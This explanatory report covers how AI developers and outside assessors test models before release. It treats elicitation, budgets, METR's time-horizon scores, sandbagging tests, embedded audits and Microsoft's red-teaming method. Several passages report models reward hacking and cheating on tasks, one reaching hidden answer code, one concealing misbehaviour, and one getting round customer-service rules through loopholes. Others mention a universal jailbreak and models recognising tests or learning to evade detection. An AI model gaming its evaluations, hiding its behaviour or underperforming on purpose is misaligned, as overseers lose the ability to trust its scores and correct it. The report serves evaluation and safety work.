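# Lessons from pre-release risk assessment, outside audits and red teaming of AI models, and how they can be shared

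## How AI models are assessed before release, and which lessons others can use

In a pre-release risk assessment, AI developers examine whether a new model could contribute to serious harm and decide what to do about it. The harms considered are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that act on their own against their developer's intentions. The developer's own staff do most of the testing. Outside assessors repeat some of it, add their own tests or check the developer's reasoning. Some of these assessors are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley, California. Others are consulting firms or government institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

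Many of these organisations have published lessons from this work. Much of what they learned is useful to anyone who tests a model, but some of it applies to only one model, and some would help attackers or competitors if published. Telling these apart requires knowing how an assessment works.

### From threat model to release decision

An assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause harm, what they would need, and where an AI model would help them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that its members choose broad areas of risk, then work with specialists in each area to write threat scenarios, drawing on historical data and expert projections of what models will be able to do. The AI Security Institute calls this work risk modelling in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*,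 and explains that it has to come first because a high score on a coding test means little for public safety until someone has traced how that skill would lead to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it would treat a model as dangerous without further protection. Companies usually set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a public document that ties test results to safeguards. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contain capability thresholds, nine name conditions for halting a release, and eight name conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021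 offered. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Someone has to judge whether a test score means that a model has crossed a threshold like that. The UK institute wants to settle in advance which results would count, but has described this as a long-term ambition. The Frontier Model Forum offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to call for new safeguards. Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

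Next come the capability evaluations, tests of what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds, and they differ a good deal in cost:

- In a relative capability assessment, testers compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough, mostly on automated benchmarks. This takes days, and for a model well behind the leaders it is often sufficient.
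- In a bottleneck assessment, they check whether the model supplies the particular skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory skill in the case of a novice. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something turns up.
- In a threat simulation, people work through a stand-in for the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. Such studies give the most direct evidence and are too expensive to run on every model.

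The UK institute arranges its work in similar tiers, from automated tests that take a few days to expert testing and human studies that take several weeks. If a quicker tier produces a worrying result, the institute moves to the next one.

A model can score low on a test either because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They reword their prompts, give the model extra training, or improve the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control program that lets a model carry out a task. They also ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer every request, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close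 to what a determined user might get out of a model.

If the model does have a dangerous ability, evaluators then test its safeguards: refusal training, filters, monitors and limits on access. Red teamers, who attack a system on purpose and with permission, try to get round them. Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with manual attacks by specialist teams, according to Sweta Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. When an attack succeeds, the developer fixes the weakness and the red teamers try again. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the process as a cycle of testing and fixing that continues until the developer decides whether to release the model.

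Someone must then judge how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. Some developers set out this judgement in a risk report, which uses evidence to argue how dangerous their models are. The misalignment section of Anthropic's report (on models pursuing aims that their developer did not intend) opens with a threat model, defines its terms, and then argues for eight claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then assesses each pathway to harm separately, lists limitations and gives an overall verdict. The claims use terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which shows how much the result depends on expert judgement.

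The last step is deciding whether and how to release the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may separate the people who decide from the people who test, so that project pressure does not directly affect the testers. Those who decide need the authority to stop a release, and they formally accept any remaining risk. They may release the model, restrict who can use it, or postpone the release. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, though according to NPR the card can contain little about how the testers reached their results.

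Real assessments are less orderly than this. Testers run several kinds of test at once, and a capability result may lead them to revisit the threat model. Some risks also arise before release, since a developer's staff use a model internally long before the public does, and thieves could steal it during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point in criticizing the older practice of giving outside testers only the final version, shortly before launch.

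### Evaluation, red teaming, review and audit

Writers on AI often use these four words interchangeably. Asking what the person doing the work is trying to find out makes them easier to tell apart.

Evaluators examine what a model can do or how it tends to behave, while red teamers test whether a particular protection can be broken. One successful attack shows that it can, but a week of failed attacks shows only that these people did not manage it in a week. Usage of the terms varies. The AI Security Institute includes specialists' exploration of a model's capabilities under "expert red teaming", while OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for attacks on safeguards and calls the other activity expert probing. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked biologists and other specialists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much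 it would help a novice. A reader who finds "expert red teaming" in a system card should check which of the two activities the developer means.

The reviewer of a risk report instead judges whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence, which can be done without access to the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used only Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had much more information, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed another section of the same report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its reviewers could not have reached that finding from a capability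 score alone, because it depends on how the evidence compares with a threshold Anthropic set.

An auditor uses non-public information to check whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes something close to this. Assessors would try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims one at a time, under rules adapted from auditing in other high-stakes industries. The field mostly lacks such a standard. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI says that none yet exists for assessments by outsiders working inside a company. An auditor can still hold a company to its own safety framework, but that is a weaker test because the company wrote it. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for independent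 evaluators to certify any system as safe.

### From 2023 to 2026

The practice is only a few years old. The list of evaluations accompanying METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins with one of GPT-4 and Claude, dated 17 March 2023, and OpenAI traces its use of independent evaluations to the launch of GPT-4. The first company safety framework appeared in September 2023, and from November the UK government built up its institute, which later began joint testing with its US counterpart. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to have one. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried assessing participating companies as a whole, including their unreleased models, on a schedule independent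 of any launch. Embedded assessments followed, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic announced the first, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic said on 15 October it had admitted six METR employees on similar terms. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its pilot assessors.

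### Method, process and the particular model

This testing produces three kinds of findings: how to test, how to organise testing, and what a particular model can do. A single published report often mixes all three, so readers at other organisations have to separate them before deciding what to adopt.

Testers who adjust their prompts and tools until a model does well on a set of tasks, and then report its score on those same tasks, will overestimate the model's ability. The AI Security Institute therefore uses one set of tasks for this adjustment, called elicitation, and a separate set for measurement, as is usual in machine learning. Any developer or assessor can do the same with any model. The advice will still apply when stronger models come out, and it does not help anyone plan an attack.

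Lessons about method usually transfer, but there are exceptions. Some methods need resources that few organisations have. OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to test how dangerous malicious users could make it, and asked outsiders to criticise the experiment because hardly anyone outside the large developers could have repeated it. Other methods are sensitive. Detailed risk modelling often requires information about specific paths to harm, and the UK institute wants to avoid revealing its full testing methodology even to the companies whose models it tests. Individual benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once the models score near the maximum, so the principle of testing on new tasks stays useful for longer than any particular set of tasks.

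Outside evaluators can run short of time before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four, according to a SecureBio disclosure reported by NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The AI Security Institute prepares for such deadlines by preregistration. Before it receives a model, its staff design the tests, review and approve them, and draft the report of results, which leaves less to do once they have access. The Frontier Model Forum is more reserved about preregistration, arguing that testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it, so a plan fixed in advance can hinder their work.

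Another institute can weigh both views and set up its own procedure without knowing anything about Astra. Lessons about process concern schedules, contracts and the division of work, which are much the same for any model, and publishing them reveals little that an attacker could use. Contracts are the main obstacle to sharing these lessons. Under OpenAI's published sample terms, the terms of an assessor's agreement are themselves confidential, so an assessor may need permission to share what it has learned about negotiating access.

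Findings about what a particular model can do are harder to share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is kept private because malicious actors could use it, and some because it is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity greatly limited what METR could publish in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could accelerate other developers. The published estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown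 calls* reported. Without the redacted evidence, other companies cannot check that figure or learn how to make the same measurement themselves.

Such findings also go out of date fastest. METR's review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November 2026 but covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. This delay may well become more of a problem as results go out of date sooner and become harder to replace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

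An outdated result still has one use, as a baseline for relative capability assessments, which compare a new model with an older one. But if the testers did not record the harness and prompts they used, the old score is nearly useless for this purpose, because nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better elicitation.

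## Measuring what a model can do

A capability score measures a model together with its harness and budget. Testers who improve the harness or let the model work for longer can get a much higher score from the same model.

The test setup mattered less when models only answered questions and a tester just typed in a prompt and graded the answer. Models now also work through long tasks in a loop. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the commands it issues, returns the results, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) collects the company's lessons from outside tests of such systems. One example comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's ranges when the harness used compaction, a way of keeping the relevant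 parts of a long task in view as its record grows. Testers who left compaction out would have underestimated the model, and they could not have known this from the score alone.

The budget can matter just as much. Testers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cyber-range evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget the institute tried, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might get further. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

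### Three claims and what each one needs

OpenAI asks testers to decide what they want to claim before they choose a harness, because a good set-up for one claim can be a poor one for another.

Evaluators who want to claim that a model can or cannot do a certain kind of task should test it with the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably have, including the best available harness and tools and enough budget to use them. Their report should describe the set-up, give the tokens, money and time spent, and explain why the set-up is a fair proxy for the ability being measured. OpenAI calls it a measurement failure when an avoidably weak set-up holds the score down. Outsiders can also recommend changes to such tests, as METR did for OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, according to METR's *Updates*.

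To claim that one model outperforms another, testers have to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. They can run both models in one harness, or choose a few standard harnesses beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum adds that they should prompt both models in the same way, repeat the test with varied prompts, and compare models at similar stages of development. But a standard harness may lack a feature that one of the models needs, so the comparison can understate what that model can do. If testers instead run each model in its own best harness, OpenAI wants them to label the result a comparison of systems.

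METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement with a fixed set-up. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to how long people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The choice of 50% makes a large difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

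A fixed set-up also has to change from time to time, and then old and new scores can no longer be compared directly. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and moved to different testing software. It re-evaluated models under the new set-up and found that the estimates had changed mostly because of the new tasks and random noise, and relatively little because of the software. If METR had tested only new models on the new suite, readers could not have distinguished progress in the models from the effects of changing the test.

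Whether safeguards are strong enough depends on who is attacking them, so testers first decide whom the safeguards should stop. They then build the strongest attack that such a person could credibly mount within a stated budget. Their report should describe the safeguards in force, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed. OpenAI reports that specialists at the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 this way and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had given them. The specialists built their own harness. If they had only typed in prompts, their results would have supported only a much narrower claim about resistance to simple attempts.

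### What a low success rate means in practice

Testers often report how frequently a model succeeds at a fixed budget. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of one success, because an attacker who can afford many attempts may not mind failing most of them.

A low success rate per attempt can make a model look nearly useless for a task, even when an attacker could succeed by retrying. In an invented example, each attempt costs $100 and succeeds 5% of the time. With a success rate of p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 20 here. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a success is c/p, or $2,000. Ten attempts, for $1,000, give a chance of at least one success of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Forty-five attempts, for $4,500, raise it to about 90%.

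These figures assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the model instead always succeeds against one target in twenty and never against the others, its average success rate is still 5%, but ten attempts on a randomly chosen target also have only a 5% chance of producing a success, and no amount of spending produces one against most targets. Smaller differences between targets also raise the cost. If the chance is 9% for half of the targets and 1% for the rest, the average is again 5%, but the expected cost per success, averaged over the targets, is about $5,600.

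Attempts can also affect one another. A failed attack may alert the defender, which makes the next one harder, or teach the attacker something, which makes it easier. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, which is simple for someone trying to get into a computer system but much harder for someone making a substance whose quality shows only later. Testers can partly address these problems by repeating attempts on each task and reporting a success rate for each, since an average over all tasks hides important differences between them.

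### Scores that come out too high

A model's score is a lower bound on its ability only if the model completed the tasks as intended. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well by a shortcut, can push the score above what the model can really do. OpenAI gives METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 as an example. The model's initial success rate corresponded to a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and when METR counted only the genuine ones, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

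METR (2026) faced a harder case in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more of it than in any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
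|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a defect. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows because it did not have to. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for the shortcut. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

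METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This approach is reasonable for a model close to the trend, but it would be a poor way to detect a model well ahead of it, which is the case an evaluator most needs to catch.

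METR published all three values, so readers can see how much the result depends on a scoring decision. Its staff also suspect that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Two organisations could therefore test the same model and correctly report different rates of cheating.

Better detection of cheating can change a model's score, though sometimes only slightly. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected a result in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved detection program had flagged nine "unintended solutions" that the original had missed. Anthropic marked those nine as wrong instead of running the test again, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. Because the score depended on the detector as well as the model's answers, a report that gives a score without describing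 how the testers looked for cheating leaves out part of the measurement.

Contamination also inflates scores. It occurs when tasks or answers are in a model's training data, or when the model can find them during the test. The model may then be remembering or looking up an answer that it appears to work out. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it has tried to solve it. Developers can also search their own training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on decontamination before the benchmark results. Outside assessors usually cannot search the training data, so they have to depend on new tasks.

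Contamination and cheating can overlap. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol got hold of hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counted this as cheating, but it also fits OpenAI's definition of contamination, which covers answers a model can discover during a test. A record of what happened matters more than the label, because the remedy depends on how the answer was exposed. A tester has to replace a task that has leaked into training data, but can repair an environment that exposes its answers.

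### Scores that come out too low

Refusals can hide an ability, so OpenAI wants reports to state whether refusals affected the results and in how many samples. It gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a less restricted, "railfree" one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company similarly used a helpful-only variant, with reduced safety training, to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. In these tests, the variant outperformed Claude Opus 5 but fell a little short of Claude Mythos 5.1.

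Broken tasks can also lower scores. A task may have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous prompt, missing files or a scoring rule that rejects correct work. OpenAI considers such faults common enough to check for every time. Faults can also raise a score, for instance when the model can read the answer file.

When a model loses marks on a test, it is not always obvious whether the model or the test is at fault. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, customers asked for changes that the rules did not allow, and the scoring guide expected the model to refuse. The model lost marks because it found indirect ways to give the customers what they wanted. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes two accounts of this from Anthropic. The system card describes the behaviour as exploiting a loophole, and says it stopped once the instructions made the intention explicit. The model's announcement praises it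 as creative problem solving that the benchmark had not anticipated. Both descriptions are defensible, so a company that wants to use the score has to know whether the testers treated the lost marks as deserved or as an error in the test.

### Tests that the model recognises

Testers worry that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which they call sandbagging. A model trained to pursue some goal might underperform if a high score would lead its developer to retrain it or withhold it from release.

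Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by telling the model, in effect, that doing well could have such consequences. The model still answered correctly. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on both versions of one sandbagging test and 99.6% on another. Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples with the sandbagging incentive and 0% of the comparison samples.

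The high scores are good evidence that the model did not hide its abilities in these tests. They are weaker evidence about what it would do elsewhere, since in about half of the samples it may have answered well because it recognised the kind of test it was in. The 0% suggests that the artificial incentive helped the model recognise the test, so a more natural scenario might produce less awareness and a more convincing result. Without the reasoning traces, Apollo could have reported only the high scores.

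METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces when evaluating its models since GPT-5.

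This check works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR credited OpenAI for avoiding training against its models' reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Even so, METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam was more pessimistic, writing in a statement reported by NPR that people are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of any very long-term goal. Mallen was describing what current models have shown so far, while Selsam was concerned about how much longer tests like Apollo's will work.

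### METR's evaluations as its tasks ran out

METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports. It produced twelve in partnership with a developer and three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement. Its estimates have become much less precise over the past year.

In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of about thirteen. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot do to locate the model's limit. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could no longer locate its limit with any precision. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration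 of early 2026 might have been real or might have been a statistical artefact.

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had access through Anthropic's API for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. It did not try to establish whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final version.

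Anthropic's system card concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It described the outside testing as consistent with this. METR's October study, which had much deeper access, estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

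The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. If the total is about double and AI accounts for most of the increase, the part due to AI could still be below Anthropic's threshold. But the findings lead readers to expect quite different things, largely because they rest on different kinds of evidence. Task scores can help answer METR's first question, about what the model could do for researchers. METR's second question is how fast one company's research was already moving, which nobody can work out from a model's performance on five tasks.

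The newest work, by Kinniment and colleagues, appeared on 20 November and addresses the shortage of hard tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the work adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

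These additions solve one problem but make the results harder to reproduce. A program can check whether code runs, and a tester elsewhere can run the same program, but people have to judge whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and their opinions may differ. Another organisation that wants to repeat this part of METR's work will need the scoring criteria, and probably some examples of scored answers, to get comparable results.

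### How far test results carry over to real work

Critics of the time horizon had objected to the earlier tasks for the same reason. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's tasks allow automatic scoring, involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and rarely penalise mistakes or waste. METR had listed these differences itself. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether models could replace large numbers of workers.

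Companies have begun to publish figures on their own work that allow a rough comparison with test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, about 11 hours at 50% success, is well above what those figures suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data from OpenAI and Google that benchmarks greatly overestimate what models can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He attributes much of the gap to testers choosing tasks that a program can mark, which are tidier than ordinary work.

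The comparison is imperfect, since the tasks, models and scoring all differ, and the company figures are OpenAI's own estimates. Still, Naam has a good case that nobody should read a time horizon as the length of job a model can take over in an office. OpenAI's figures also vary too much by type of work for a single number to summarize them well. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

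Some dangerous-capability scores should be discounted less than others, though. An attacker soon finds out whether a break-in worked, so many cyber tasks are closer to the benchmark than research is, and a high cyber score should be taken closer to face value. For other fields, Mallen's caution to NPR applies: it is very difficult to know how much a result means outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that testers face more sources of variation as they move from a model to a system and then to several agents working together.

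### OpenAI's interest, and a gap in its advice

OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders set up their tests, because its models are among those tested. It asks assessors of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding harness, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. That is convenient, but a competitor's model may not do its best in a harness that OpenAI built. OpenAI also correctly warns that testers who give attackers too large a budget could overstate how weak the safeguards are. Whoever sets the budget therefore has a good deal of control over the result, and a developer will usually prefer a modest one.

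However, much of the advice goes against OpenAI's interests, because stronger elicitation makes a model look more dangerous and can bring it closer to the thresholds that trigger costly safeguards. The advice is also easy to check, since any tester can run the test with a different harness or budget and see whether the score changes. Other organisations can safely adopt the general method, but it would be better if they chose the shared harness and the attacker's budget themselves, or left both to someone who does not sell models.

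A developer can also influence what an outside evaluator publishes. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

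OpenAI says in a footnote that its playbook does not settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Methods for measuring capability are hard to apply here. They involve pushing the model as hard as possible to get its best performance, which may change the behaviour a tester wants to observe when the model is left alone. A harness that supports longer tasks may also bring out kinds of misbehaviour that a short test would never show.

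Good results are also harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

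### What a report must state for others to reuse the method

OpenAI proposes a list of items for future standards, to the extent that security and confidentiality allow. STREAM, a published standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous capabilities, covers some of the same ground. With additions from the cases above, a report should give:

- the claim that the test supports, whether about the most a model can do, how it compares with another, or how well its safeguards hold;
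- the kinds of task and the way of scoring them, including the criteria for any answer that a person has to judge;
- the exact system, with the version of the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the harness and any safeguards in force;
- the budget in steps, tokens, attempts, time and money, the expected cost of a success where that makes sense, and whether performance was still improving when the testers stopped;
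- the methods of elicitation, and how closely the test resembles the situation in the claim;
- the checks for reward hacking, contamination, broken tasks, refusals, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, with the number of confirmed cases and their effect on the score.

If testers can reasonably score doubtful cases in more than one way, they should publish the result for each way, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another organisation can then apply its own scoring rule without repeating the test.

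## Red teaming products and safeguards

Red teamers first agree with the developer on which product or safeguard they may attack and what result would count as a failure. Microsoft's AI Red Team starts from the harm a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that a team working in this order is more likely to find problems that matter in practice than one that starts from attack techniques.

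The team then decides whom to imitate, which might be a criminal with time and technical skill or an ordinary user who sets off a failure by accident. The results hold only for that kind of user. The testers then try to cause failures, changing their approach as they learn from each attempt. When an attack works, they record it in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it.

At Microsoft, the red team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them. The red team then attacks again, because a fix may stop only the exact attack reported or may create a new weakness. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several such rounds.

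### How Microsoft describes a finding

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning systems. From 2021 to October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. Some were models, usually hosted in the cloud for other software to call, and others were systems, meaning assistants, plug-ins and applications with a model built in. In 2021 the team concentrated on application security, but since then it has increasingly looked for harmful content as well.

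To keep such different work comparable, the team describes every finding in five parts: the system, the actor whom the testers imitated, the tactics, techniques and procedures they used, the weakness that let the attack succeed, and the impact. Where possible it takes the names of tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks that the research organisation MITRE maintains. Four of the paper's five case studies look like this, leaving out how the testers did it:

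| System | Actor | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-processing application | Malicious user | Outdated software component | Unauthorised access to internal resources |
| Advanced language model | Scammer | Insufficient safety training | Victims lose money or have their identity stolen |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Poor safety training | Possible harm to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Average user | Bias in the model | Images that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

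The table shows that the scam and the distressed user both trace back to safety training, though their stories have little in common, so the people who train the model should look at them together. Better training would not have fixed the video application, where the developers updated the component and isolated it from the rest of the network. Teams at different companies can compare findings in the same way. A weakness found in several unrelated products probably comes from something they share. When several different weaknesses lead to the same impact, each needs its own repair.

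Naming the actor also helps judge how serious a finding is. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to get it, even if the words are identical. A list of harmful outputs alone would not include this difference.

The scheme's five parts do not record how long the attack took, how much inside knowledge the testers had, or whether the repair held, all of which another organisation would want to know. Microsoft's team does not present the scheme as a finished standard, and invites others to use the parts that suit them.

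### Microsoft's eight lessons

Half of the lessons concern scope. The paper advises teams to understand what a system can do and where people will use it, since both affect which tests are worth running. A small model that knows little about weapons may not need testing for that risk. A given model is more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. Useful abilities can also create weaknesses. The larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may have made them more likely to follow harmful ones.

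Attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Researchers have published attacks that use a model's internal values to compute an input that will make it misbehave. These attacks take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Microsoft's testers found that simple methods often worked as well or better, and real attackers tend to prefer them. The paper also warns that language models amplify old security risks and add new ones, so a team that tests only the model will miss faults like the one in the video application. Finally, it distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking, because a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined. When Microsoft's team studied whether a persuasive model could run scams, it had to define the harm before anyone could measure it.

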